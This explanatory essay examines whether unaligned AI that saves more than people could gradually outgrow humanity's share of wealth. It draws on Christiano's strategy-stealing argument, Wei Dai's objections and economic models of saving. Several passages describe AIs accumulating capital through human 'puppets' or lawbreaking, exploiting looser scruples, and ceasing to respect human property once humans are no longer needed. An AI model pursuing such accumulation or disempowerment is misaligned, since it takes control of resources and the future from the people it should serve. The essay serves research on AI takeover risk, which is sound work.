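# Could patient AI slowly outgrow humanity's share of wealth?

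## What does it mean for humans to lose wealth share without a conflict?

Humans could lose wealth share peacefully if AI systems came to own part of the world's capital and reinvested everything they earned from it, while people spent some of their own capital income on living. The AI-owned part would then grow faster, and the human fraction of all wealth would fall without theft or war. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind unaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their human makers or owners do not share. People could be getting much richer throughout, which is one reason these writers disagree about whether the outcome would be bad.

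### Christiano's 99-to-1 case

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. We can expect humans to decide about 99% of what happens in the long run only if they can keep pace with the AI. Christiano calls the claim that they can the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources and aligned AI to help them could do something analogous and gain about as much. The assumption concerns flexible influence, which its holders can decide later how to use. If it holds, humanity can divide itself into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Each group copies the AI and does as well as the AI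 on average, so humans keep their 99%.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* contains a proof of this for an idealised game in which each player chooses an action and the rules, which treat all players alike, divide a fixed prize among them. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation. It splits into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposition, and each team chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the opposition. By symmetry, each team's expected share equals the opposition's, so the opposition can expect at most 1/k of the prize. Setting k to 100 gives the 99-to-1 case.

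The guarantee holds only if the coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions and includes a majority of the players. Taylor constructs a game in which any side with more than half of the players can take nearly everything, so humans could no longer rely on the argument if they fell below half. The guarantee also assumes that every player wants only a larger share of the prize.

Christiano's post discusses eleven ways the assumption could fail. The eleventh, "Other preferences", is that people care about much besides their influence over the long-run future. Suppose the AI puts its whole 1% into gaining future influence, while humans put in a tenth of their 99% and use the rest for their present lives. The odds, meaning the resources humans have committed to this goal divided by those unaligned AI has committed, fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1. The AI may then end up with about 10% of the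 influence (9.2% if influence is exactly proportional to what each side puts in).

This differs from the more familiar ways copying could fail. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* retells the argument with hedge funds: a fund that has lost a tenth of its money to a rival splits the remainder into nine funds of the rival's size, and each copies the rival. According to the essay, this might fail mainly because the copier does not understand the rival's strategy or lacks the means to carry it out. Neither is much of an obstacle to saving. Reinvesting all of one's income is a very simple strategy, and anyone whose needs are covered could do it. People would decline to copy it because they would rather have something else, and an aligned AI would help them spend because it does what they want.

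Christiano expected the effect to be a one-time advantage for the AI. Whether it recurs every year depends on how saving works.

### Wealth, saving and patience

A group's wealth is the value of everything it owns, less its debts. Most of the wealth that matters here is capital, which Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel define in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) as everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's scissors or the machines in a factory. In an automated economy, capital would consist largely of robots, computer chips and the power plants that run them. Capital earns its owner a return (r), which is the year's income and price gains as a fraction of the wealth invested. The owner consumes part of the return and saves, or reinvests, the rest.

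A family with $1,000,000 invested at 5% receives $50,000 a year. If it spends $20,000, the consumed share of its capital income (c) is 40%, its spending rate (m) is 2% of its wealth, and its wealth grows by the remaining 3%. In general, m equals c times the rate of return (r), and wealth grows at r minus m, leaving wages aside.

AI systems can consume too, by spending their income on the things they want. An unaligned AI is therefore a growing rival only while it puts off that spending. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of humanity accidentally handing a tenth of its influence to an AI that wants paperclips. If the AI turns all of that influence into paperclips, humanity loses the tenth and no more.

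Patience is the willingness to put off a benefit. Economists measure it by a discount rate (ρ), which is how quickly an agent's concern for a benefit falls as the benefit gets further away in time. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 23 years away counts half as much as the same benefit now. At 0.1%, the benefit would have to be almost 700 years away to count half as much. A patient agent has a low discount rate and tends to save more, because a dollar reinvested today will buy more later and the agent doesn't much mind waiting.

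### Share as against amount

A group's wealth share is the fraction of all wealth it owns, and it falls when the group's wealth grows more slowly than everyone else's. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that AI will more or less freeze these shares. Once everybody has equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate, however high. The argument also requires everybody to reinvest the same fraction of their income, because otherwise shares change even when returns are identical.

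Suppose that humans own 99 units of wealth and unaligned AI owns 1, and that all capital returns 200% a year, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The AI reinvests everything, so its wealth triples each year. Humans spend half of their income, so their wealth doubles. After ten years, human wealth and spending have both grown 1,024-fold. Humans own about 101,000 units and the AI owns about 59,000, so the human share has dropped from 99% to 63%. After twenty years, humans are about a million times richer than at the start, but their share is just under 3%.

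Some people care about humanity's share of wealth because it affects what humans can bargain for and who directs the long-run future. Beren, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), thinks almost everyone could live in great abundance while humanity gives up control of everything that comes later. Others, such as the economist Robin Hanson, care only about how much wealth humans have. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that in a vast, rich universe the "retirement income" from human property would buy a comfortable life.

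Humans' share of wealth can fall very far without making them worse off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model for its computations in which human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, both x and s equal 1, so people remain as well off as before when x equals 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands a thousand times more productive, humans need only 0.1% of all resources to be as well off as they were. The economics site Econlib (2011) published a similar argument that in an ultra-productive world, a tiny holding would make its owner rich by current standards.

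The formula makes the amount-only view look somewhat stronger than it is, because people also need land, food and energy, and Mohseni notes that technology reduces the quantities they need only up to a point. He also objects that growth makes people cheap to satisfy but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to satisfy them. People who are content with a thousandth of the economy therefore still need to be able to keep it.

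### What the worry assumes

Humans lose share in this slow way only if four things hold together:

- AIs own capital, or at least control the income from it.
- AIs and people respect each other's property.
- AIs save a larger part of their income than people do.
- The difference in saving lasts long enough to matter.

AIs could gain ownership through legal reform. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. They propose this for safety, arguing that under present law humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. AIs could also gain ownership without such reform. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that human managers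 under competitive pressure might let an AI administer the proceeds of its own services, or that an AI might act through human "puppets" or break the law.

Beren expects AIs to acquire capital even if humans start out owning all of it, because owners cannot price every deal to capture all the value it creates. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth, they are down to half after 69 rounds, even if they save every cent. This leakage can give AIs their first capital, but it doesn't show that AIs are thriftier than humans.

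Critics object most strongly to the premise that property rights will hold. Hanson thinks that a law acceptable to both humans and AIs matters more than whether AIs have the right values, and that people can prosper under it even with no skills left to sell. Mohseni doubts that such a law would hold. Rights to trade and own things restrain a strong party only while continued trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and in his model an AI gains nothing from trading with humans once it no longer needs them. The law would then need some other means of enforcement. If another AI enforced it, people's protection would depend on whether that AI cared about them. A constraint built into the AI itself could also enforce the law, but that would be a form of alignment.

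*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and robbing them. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, robbing them too heavily drives them away and lowers the robber's future income. People who are trapped can instead threaten to produce only what they need to live on. Both restraints depend on what people will produce in future, so they protect workers better than they would protect the idle owners of an automated economy, whose wealth share is in question here.

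If property rights do hold, Growiec and colleagues foresee a "dual" economy in which humans and AIs accumulate physical capital side by side and the human part gradually shrinks to a negligible share. They derive this from the declining contribution of human work to production. They deliberately leave preferences unspecified, so their forecast isn't evidence about saving. They also warn that two economies on one finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Secure property and continued AI growth are therefore premises in tension, because the longer the AI economy grows, the more reason AIs have to want what humans own.

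An AI can be unaligned without being thrifty. In Patel's 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell argued that somebody who never has enough capital, say because they want to explore the universe, will rationally save more than somebody whose wants are soon met, and will own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas replied that people don't usually want accumulation for its own sake. Once they have enough pleasures, they seek admiration, and historically they have built libraries with the money. Patel answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because their part of the economy would grow faster than the rest, and Imas conceded that he had no reply to that version of the argument. Whether any AI would be such an exception depends on how people build and train AI systems, and the interview does not settle it.

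The time required depends on the size of the gap in growth rates. With returns of 200%, the AI in the example above overtakes humanity in the twelfth year. If all humans behaved like the family with 5% returns and a 2% spending rate, an AI that earned the same returns, started with 1% of all wealth and spent nothing would need more than two centuries to catch up. Beren thinks there will be enough time, because he expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries. He estimates that building the space infrastructure to capture most of the sun's energy would take centuries even with optimistic growth, and that settling the galaxy would take hundreds of thousands of years. Over such periods, a difference of a percentage point or two would be more than enough for AI to overtake humanity, if that difference lasted through every change in laws, owners and AI systems.

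## Is the loss a one-time cost, or does it compound?

Whether the loss compounds depends on how people's spending changes as they get richer. If they spend the same fraction of their wealth every year, the loss compounds until their share is close to zero. If they set aside part of their wealth and never spend it, or if their spending grows much more slowly than their wealth, their share falls at first and then levels off. Christiano and a critic, Wei Dai, disagreed about this in 2019, and arithmetic settles part of their dispute.

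### The basic equation

Call human wealth H and the wealth of unaligned AI A, and suppose that both earn the same return r. The AI reinvests everything, so A grows at the rate r. People spend a fraction m of their wealth each year, so H grows at r minus m. When we divide H by A to get the odds, the growth that both sides have in common cancels:

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−mt)

Because the return no longer appears in the formula, people lose ground at the same speed in an economy with 3% returns as in one with 300% returns, provided they spend the same fraction of their wealth in both. If people start with 99 times as much wealth as AI, the two hold equal wealth when e^(mt) equals 99, which takes about 4.6/m years.

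| Human spending rate (m) | Human share after 100 years | Years until parity | Years until humans own 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92 | 184 |
| 2% | 93% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.5% | 98.4% | 919 | 1,838 |

The cancellation is exact only if income and spending flow continuously. If both instead occur once a year, each year multiplies the odds by 1 − m/(1 + r), and a population with 5% returns and a 2% spending rate reaches parity after 239 years instead of 230.

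Humanity's share of wealth falls slowly at first, because a small AI fortune takes up little of the total even when it grows fast. At a spending rate of 2%, humans lose only 0.02 percentage points in the first year and still own more than 97% after 50 years. When the two shares are nearly equal, humans lose half a percentage point every year. Once their share falls to half, they no longer have the majority that the proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* requires.

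The return cancels only because we held m fixed. If people spend a fixed fraction of their income, m rises with the return. A population that consumes 40% of its capital income spends 2% of its wealth at a 5% return, but 20% at a 50% return, and it then reaches parity in 23 years. Faster growth therefore speeds up the loss if people spend a fixed fraction of their income, but not if they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, so forecasters have to state which fraction they expect to stay constant.

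### Unequal returns, AI spending and wages

The basic equation leaves out three things that could differ between humans and AIs. With them included, the odds grow each year at this rate:

(human return − AI return) − (human spending rate − AI spending rate) + (wages ÷ human wealth)

A difference in returns has the same effect as a difference in spending. If people spend 2% of their wealth each year and the AI also earns one percentage point more than they do, the odds shrink by 3% a year and parity comes after 153 years. If people earn two points more than the AI, they can spend 2% a year without losing share. Gaps of this size exist between groups of people today. Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and Piketty, in *Accounting for Wealth-Inequality Dynamics*, estimate that from 1984 to 2014 the wealthiest tenth of French adults earned 4.1% a year before tax and capital gains, and everyone else 2.7%,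 mainly because the wealthy held more shares and fewer savings deposits. A lasting gap of 1.4 points in the AI's favor would by itself bring odds of 99 to 1 down to parity in about 330 years.

An AI might earn more because it invests better, or because it has fewer scruples about how it makes money. Christiano raises the second possibility, noting that people have preferences about how they acquire resources and that an agent without such preferences could get rich faster. He thinks strong preferences about this would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he is not confident of that.

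The AI's spending slows the loss, because only the difference between the two spending rates matters. If people spend 2% and the AI spends 1%, parity comes after 460 years instead of 230. Spending has this effect only if it uses up resources, as making paperclips does, or pays people for something. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a toy economy in which the AI's spending does neither. Two humans and an AI pass a single unit of wealth around by buying services from one another. The AI sells the better service, so a human gains more immediately by buying from it. But the AI then buys only from itself, so the wealth never returns to the humans. If the humans care enough about later rewards, each does better by trading only with the other, and this is an equilibrium.

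Nobody in the toy economy uses anything up, so this is a way to lose share that the basic equation misses. The humans' restraint is less plausible in a large population. With only two humans, the money one spends on the other soon comes back, but among billions, a person who turned down the better service would get almost none of it back.

Wages can stop the loss entirely. People who cover all their spending from wages can reinvest all their capital income, just as the AI does. Even people who spend more than their wages can keep part of the wealth permanently, as a model in *Wealth and income inequality in the long run* (Lieberknecht and Vermeulen, 2022) shows. It is a standard growth model, in which capital and labour produce output, with two groups that save at different rates. A group's wealth share falls whenever it is larger than the group's income share multiplied by the ratio of its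 saving rate to the economy's average. In the long run, the wealth share equals that product.

Suppose the AI saves all of its income, people save a fifth of theirs, and all wages go to people. If wages permanently make up 60% of all income, the formula puts the long-run human share of wealth at 37.5%. The human share settles at about 11% if wages are 30% of income, and at about 3% if they are 10%. With no wages, it falls to zero. When returns are equal, a group that lives only on capital has the same share of income as of wealth, so if it saves a smaller fraction of its income than average, its share of wealth keeps falling.

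The French figures show how far wages can protect the wealth share of people who save less. Garbinti and colleagues calculate what would happen if the saving rates of 1984 to 2014 lasted indefinitely. In those years the wealthiest tenth saved about 25% of their income and everyone else saved 2.4%. The poorer nine-tenths would still end up with 17% of all wealth, because they receive 83% of labour income. The economy would take 49 years to get halfway to that distribution.

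Wages protect low savers in these models because capital needs human workers. As a thrifty group accumulates machines that people have to operate, the return on each extra machine falls until the group's wealth grows no faster than the economy. If machines can run machines, the return need not fall. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect wages to keep a stable share of national income if AI remains a tool, or if some essential tasks still need people. If AI can do every essential task, they expect the share going to wages to tend towards zero and the share going to physical capital to tend towards 100%. The wage term then fades and the basic equation applies again.

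AIs would also earn fees for their work, which would raise the growth rate of their wealth by the ratio of fees to wealth. This could matter a great deal at first for an AI with little capital. If an AI owned 1 unit and kept 0.05 units of fees a year, its wealth would grow five percentage points faster than it would from investment returns alone. Growiec and colleagues think payments for AI services could take a rapidly rising share of output for a while and then shrink, because software is easy to copy and the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce input. On that view, fees would make AI wealth grow faster early on, but not permanently.

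People might not notice the wage term shrinking. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that total labour income can fall because fewer jobs need a human, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Early on, investors may need workers' savings to build more machines, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can leave too little money for further automation. "Breakaway" is the point at which income from capital and artificial labour covers the investment by itself. After that, machine wealth no longer grows more slowly when workers lose their wages and stop saving. Edhan and Hellman also find that more artificial labour lowers human labour income if the two are close substitutes and raises it if they are not, so breakaway alone does not remove the wage term.

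### Three ways to spend a fortune

From here on, suppose again that both sides earn the same return, the AI spends nothing, and wages are negligible. How much people lose in the long run then depends on the present value of all their future spending. The present value of a future expense is the amount that would have to be invested today to just cover it.

Imagine that people divide their 99 units into two pots on the first day. One pot will pay for all their future consumption, and nobody will ever touch the other. The untouched pot grows at the same rate as the AI's single unit, so the ratio between them never changes. The spending pot grows more slowly and in the end makes up a negligible part of all wealth. So the long-run odds are simply the untouched pot divided by the AI's starting wealth:

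long-run odds = (human wealth − present value of all human spending) ÷ AI wealth

Suppose that returns are 10% and that people start with 99 units of wealth and spend a fixed 3% of their wealth every year. They spend 2.97 units in the first year, and their spending then grows by 7% a year along with their wealth. The present value of all this spending is 2.97 ÷ 0.03, or 99 units, which is everything they have. Nothing is left to grow untouched at the full 10%, so their share of total wealth goes to zero, even though they get richer every year. A lower spending rate only delays this, since the present value is 99 units for any constant fraction.

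Now suppose that people put a tenth of their wealth, 9.9 units, into an endowment that reinvests all its income for ever, and live on the other 89.1 units. As they spend down the part they live on, the ratio of human to AI wealth approaches 9.9 to 1, and the AI's share levels off at about 9%. If people spend 5% of that part each year, they still own about 91.5% of all wealth after 92 years. If they spent 5% of their whole fortune each year instead, they would own half by then.

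An economy could reach this result without an endowment. If people who reinvest everything own a tenth of human wealth at the start, and everyone else spends a fixed fraction, the savers' tenth has the same effect as the endowment. The human share settles at the same 91%, but the savers and their heirs end up owning nearly all of it.

**A fixed amount.** In the third case, people spend a fixed 2.97 units a year for ever. At a return of 10%, the present value of that spending is 2.97 ÷ 0.10, or 29.7 units. That leaves 69.3 units unspent, and the AI ends up with one part in 70.3, or about 1.4%. People begin by spending 3% of their wealth, as in the fixed-fraction case, but after a century their wealth has grown roughly 15,000-fold and 2.97 units are a negligible fraction of it.

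| How people spend | Present value of spending, out of 99 | AI's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of wealth every year | 99 | 100% |
| Everything except an earmarked tenth | 89.1 | 9.2% |
| 2.97 units a year for ever | 29.7 | 1.4% |

The rate of return cancels out of the basic equation, but it matters a great deal when spending is fixed. At a 5% return, the same 2.97 units of spending a year have a present value of 59.4 units, and the AI ends with 2.5% of all wealth. At 3%, that spending uses up all the income from people's capital, so human wealth stays at 99 units while the AI's keeps growing. Fast growth therefore helps the human share if people's wants stay the same, because a smaller part of their wealth can pay for those wants forever.

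Few people would freeze their standard of living while their wealth multiplied. If spending grows steadily, its present value is the first year's spending divided by the gap between the return and the growth rate of spending. With a 10% return and spending that grows by 5% a year, the 2.97 units cost 59.4 in present value, and the AI again ends with 2.5%. If spending grows by 7% a year, the cost is 99, and the result is the same as when people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth. People can therefore let their spending grow forever and lose only a little share, as long as the growth rate stays well below the return.

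Keeping spending fixed to hold on to share means giving up a lot of consumption. At a 10% return, people who spend 3% of their wealth each year reach parity after 153 years, and by then they consume about 45,000 times as much as at the start. People who keep their spending fixed still own over 98% of everything by then, but they consume no more than their ancestors did. Somebody who cares only about how well people live would choose the falling share. How people would actually spend such wealth is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

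### Christiano and Wei Dai

People care about things besides the long-run future. Christiano suggests handling this by counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. Someone who cares less about the long term then has less weight in the mix of long-term preferences. He writes that this "may give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage", but that everything else about strategy-stealing stays the same. He adds that a majority might take back this advantage, for example by taxing savers.

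This amounts to treating long-term concern as an endowment with its own budget. As long as nobody diverts that budget, the odds fall once and then stay there. The loss would also occur only once, and would probably be smaller, if spending levelled off or grew much more slowly than wealth. But if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, Christiano's claim is wrong, because the AI gains the same advantage again every year. His remedy would also change. A majority could reverse a one-time loss with a single levy, but it would need a tax every year to offset a recurring one, and would have to start while it was still a majority.

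Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, replied under the post that Christiano's answer was "too glib". He wasn't sure the advantage would come only once, but he argued that humanity could lose much of the potential value of the universe even if it did. This objection doesn't depend on compounding, and it applies to an earmarked endowment if the endowment is small. If people commit one hundredth of their wealth to the long term, they end up with just under 50% of the total, and if they commit one thousandth, they end up with 9%.

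People would also get whatever they bought with the share they gave up. Wei Dai counts the exchange as a loss if people would, after careful reflection, wish they had put much more weight on the long term. Someone who thinks people's present priorities are about right can accept all his arithmetic and still see no mistake in their choice.

Christiano accepted part of this. He worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new ways to spoil it. He was especially worried that people would hand resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which is worse than dropping out of the competition. The equation supports this. If people consume one of their 99 units, the odds fall to 98 to 1. If they give that unit to the unaligned AI, the odds fall to 98 to 2, or 49 to 1, which is about half of what they were.

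In another comment Wei Dai pointed out that the advantage may recur if people's values are not consistent over time. Suppose that every year people want to spend 5% of their wealth now and reinvest everything from next year on. If they followed this plan, the loss would be small and happen once, with the odds falling from 99 to about 94. But the next year they have the same preference and spend another 5%. They always intend to make an endowment but in practice spend a fixed fraction every year, so they reach parity in about 92 years.

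The same thing can happen between generations even if every member is consistent. If each generation spends nine-tenths of what it inherits, measured in present value, and passes on the rest, the odds fall from 99 to 9.9 and then to 0.99, so the majority is lost within two generations. An earmarked endowment limits the loss only if nobody later both wants to reopen it and can.

Wei Dai's remaining objection concerns AI that is corrigible, meaning that it lets its users correct it or shut it down. If such an AI follows its users' short-term preferences, it will also act on the mistaken ones. He expects it to do much worse than an AI that understood their real goals and planned for them with superhuman skill, especially with unaligned AIs around to exploit the errors. He compares the user to somebody playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the opponent is taking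 the better positions, but can only stop this by letting a program that plays directly to win choose every move.

Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than an instruction such as "start a car company". If users expect the resources that other agents are gathering to be more useful than their own, their AI would serve them better by doing what the others do. Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked whether an AI that served short-term preferences would conclude that people want candy and junk food, since they like the taste and refrain only for long-term reasons. Christiano replied that he had in mind wants such as control, knowledge and resources, and that people judge near-term outcomes partly by what they lead to.

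An AI that followed Christiano's reading would save unless its users decided to spend. An AI that followed the reading Demski feared would help them consume a large fraction of their wealth every year. But Wei Dai's objection about planning applies however much people spend. If their AI invests less well because it defers to them, the human return in the equation is lower, and the loss compounds. A shortfall of half a percentage point a year would bring odds of 99 to 1 down to parity in 919 years, just as spending half a percent of their wealth each year would. An endowment wouldn't protect against this, because it would earn the lower return too.

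## Do economic models say the most patient agent ends up owning everything?

In the standard models of an economy that has stopped growing, the household with the lowest discount rate ends up with all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. In a growing economy, patience alone doesn't determine who ends up with the capital, because saving also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the saver. The arithmetic so far took spending rates as given. Economists derive them from people's preferences to work out who will keep saving.

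### Why impatient people run down their wealth

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, so he didn't discount the future in his main answer. But he also worked out what people would do if they did discount it.

A woman whose discount rate (ρ) is 5% a year and whose savings earn 3% does best to start with high consumption and reduce it a little each year. If she planned to consume the same amount this year and next, she could improve the plan by shifting some spending from next year to this year. Each dollar she shifts reduces next year's consumption by $1.03, but she values that consumption about 5% less because it is a year away. As she shifts more, an extra dollar of consumption becomes worth less to her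 this year and more next year. She stops when it would be worth about 2% more next year than this year, before discounting. The same reasoning applies in every later year.

She can pay for her high early consumption only out of her capital. Ramsey concluded that such a person would use up all of it and then borrow as much as lenders allowed, until she had just enough left after interest to stay alive. If her savings earned 7%, the same woman would start with low consumption and raise it a little every year.

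Ramsey then imagined an economy of many families, each caring about all its future descendants but with its own discount rate. He assumed a minimum income needed to survive and a higher income that would satisfy every want, a state he called bliss. Families with discount rates below the interest rate increase their spending until they reach bliss, while the others cut theirs until they reach the minimum. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

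Economists now use the name "Ramsey conjecture" for the claim that in the long run the most patient households own all the capital. In Ramsey's own, milder version, the thrifty class could be large, since it includes every family whose discount rate is below the interest rate, and its members stop accumulating once they have all they want. Later economists mostly dropped the assumption that wants can be fully satisfied. Without it, patient households keep saving until the interest rate falls so far that only the most patient still want to hold capital.

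### The proofs

Robert Becker gave the first proof in 1980, for an economy in which households cannot borrow. That economy has only one state in which nothing changes from year to year, and in that state the most patient household owns everything and the others consume exactly their wages. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if households can borrow against their future wages, the less patient ones consume nothing after some finite time, because they have pledged all their wages to creditors.

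Becker's result describes a final state but does not show that an economy will reach it. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that it does, and that after some finite time the most patient household owns all the capital and keeps it. The proof assumes a fixed number of households that live forever, supply equal amounts of labour, cannot borrow and correctly foresee all future wages and interest rates. It also assumes that one household is more patient than all the others, and that each extra machine always raises output, but by an amount that shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate.

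Suppose three households have discount rates of 2%, 3% and 4%. While capital is scarce, it might return 6% after wear and tear, and all three could save. Their saving makes capital more plentiful and pushes the return down. Once the return falls below 4% for good, the least patient household starts to consume its capital, and below 3% the next one does too. Only the most patient household will hold capital when the return is 2%, so the return settles there.

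The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the "finite" time could be thousands of years. The proof also depends on households adjusting their plans continuously. Economists have constructed model economies in which households decide once per period instead, and some of these cycle for ever or behave chaotically. In *On Ramsey Equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) give an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger don't claim that either way of modelling time is right, and they warn against intuitive explanations that ignore the difference.

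Wages protect people's wealth much less in this model than in Lieberknecht and Vermeulen's, where low savers kept a share of wealth as long as they earned wages, because the two models differ in how people decide to save. People who save a fifth of their income out of habit still own something in the long run. But if people save only when the return is high enough to reward waiting, they spend everything they earn once a more patient agent has pushed the return below that level. Real people probably save partly out of habit and partly in response to returns.

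### Growth and the ρ + γg test

People who get richer every year also have a reason besides impatience to save less. Somebody who will be twice as rich in twenty years may see little point in saving to be richer still. The strength of this effect depends on curvature (γ), which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption grows. If a person consumes 1% more, the value of one further dollar falls by γ%. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, reduces it to a quarter if γ is 2, and reduces it to about 71% if γ is 0.5.

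In the best plan, the value of an extra dollar of consumption falls each year by the return minus the discount rate. Consumption therefore grows at this rate:

growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ

At a return (r) of 5%, a person with a ρ of 1% and a γ of 2 increases their consumption by 2% a year. If they live entirely on capital, their wealth also grows by 2% a year, and their spending rate (m) is the remaining 3%. In general, m equals r − (r − ρ)/γ.

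Whether people spend a constant fraction of their wealth or of their capital income when returns change, which the basic equation left open, depends on γ and ρ. People with a γ of 1 spend a fraction ρ of their wealth each year whatever the return. People with a γ of 2 and almost no impatience spend about half of their capital income, so only this second group loses share faster when returns rise.

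When the whole economy grows at the rate g, an agent keeps its share only if its consumption also grows at g, which requires a return of ρ + γg. The agent with the lowest ρ + γg can keep pace at a return too low for everyone else. It therefore survives, meaning it keeps a share of the economy, while all the others' shares shrink towards zero. If growth is zero, only ρ is left, and the test reduces to the Ramsey conjecture.

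Suppose a human has a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1.5, and an AI is less patient, with a ρ of 3%, but has a γ of only 0.5. If the economy grows by 1% a year, the human needs a return of 2.5% to keep pace and the AI needs 3.5%, so the human wins. If it grows by 5%, the human needs 8.5% and the AI only 5.5%, so the AI wins. They tie when growth is 2%. The table shows the same contest when technology fixes the return and both live on capital alone.

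| Return on capital | Human wealth grows by | AI wealth grows by | Human spending rate | AI spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 4% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 6% | 3.3% | 6% | 2.7% | 0% |

At a 5% return, the AI would need about 345 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half, and at 6% about 172 years. Fast growth favours agents whose wants do not level off, and they can outgrow more patient agents. An AI that values its millionth paperclip as much as its first has a γ of zero, so growth does not raise the return it needs.

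At returns above 6%, this AI would always gain by putting off its spending for another year, so it has no best plan and the formula no longer applies. People often forecast much higher returns than that for an automated economy. The model then implies only that such an AI would reinvest everything for as long as it expected those returns to last.

Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, proved a general form of the test for economies with risk. Each agent has a survival index, and in the long run the agent with the lowest index consumes everything. If all agents have the same beliefs and judge consumption only by its amount, the index is ρ + γg, with g reduced to account for volatility. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011) had found the same index in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*.

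Muraviev also lets people judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy's output. This can help the human a lot, because people who hate to fall behind the standard save more as it rises. If the standard rises in step with output, the human's γ of 1.5 acts like a γ of 1. The human then needs a return of 1% + g, and beats the AI as long as growth is below 4% instead of 2%. If agents care about the standard even more, the one with the highest γ survives. But the standard in this model follows the output of the whole economy. If people compared themselves only with other people, they could all fall behind the AIs without minding.

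Both models take output as given, so nobody can make the economy grow faster by saving. In an automated economy, saving would probably raise growth. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) found that when people privately own exhaustible resources, the patience of the most patient agents determines the long-run growth rate. Similarly, in the table's 5% return case, the economy first grows at nearly the human's 2.7%, and its growth rate approaches the AI's 4% as the AI comes to own most of it.

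Selection may also take a long time to matter. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, calibrated a model in which investors who are wrong about future growth lose out to investors who are right, and found the process "excessively slow". He also found that small differences in preferences can outweigh large errors, so an investor with persistently wrong beliefs may end up dominating the market. His results leave open who survives when investments are risky, a question to which the Kelly rule for maximising long-run growth is also relevant.

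### How less patient people can keep some capital

No single household owns everything in the real world, so economists have looked for assumptions that keep their models from predicting it, and many have let patience change. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) surveys models in which a household's discount rate depends on its consumption, wealth or habits. If people become less patient as they consume more, the most patient household loses its advantage as it gets rich. Each household's discount rate then moves until it equals the interest rate, so several households can keep capital.

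However, rich people seem to be more patient than poor people, not less. Models that assume this tend to be unstable, or to have several resting points, the lowest of which is a poverty trap. In Hayashi's own model, families can spend money on becoming more patient, for example through education, and society again splits in two. Those who start with enough wealth and patience invest in more patience, save more and keep getting richer. The others let their patience decay and, in his word, "perish".

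Chance can also stop one family from taking everything, and Hayashi mentions models with random discount rates. If each generation's patience is random, a thrifty founder will eventually have a spendthrift heir, so no family stays the most patient forever. This protects human families from one another, but it would protect them from an AI only if the AI's successors also varied in patience, and they wouldn't if the AI copied its goals exactly into each one.

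People might also enjoy wealth for its own sake, for the security or standing it brings. They would then hold some capital even at a return below their discount rate. In a simple case, people value both consumption and wealth with a γ of 1, and weight a given percentage rise in wealth φ times as heavily as the same rise in consumption. The same calculation then gives a spending rate of ρ/(1 + φ). With a ρ of 2% and equal weights (φ = 1), they spend 1% of their wealth each year instead of 2%, and an AI that spends nothing reaches parity with them after 460 years instead of 230. In a growing economy, a love of wealth therefore slows the decline in people's share but doesn't stop it.

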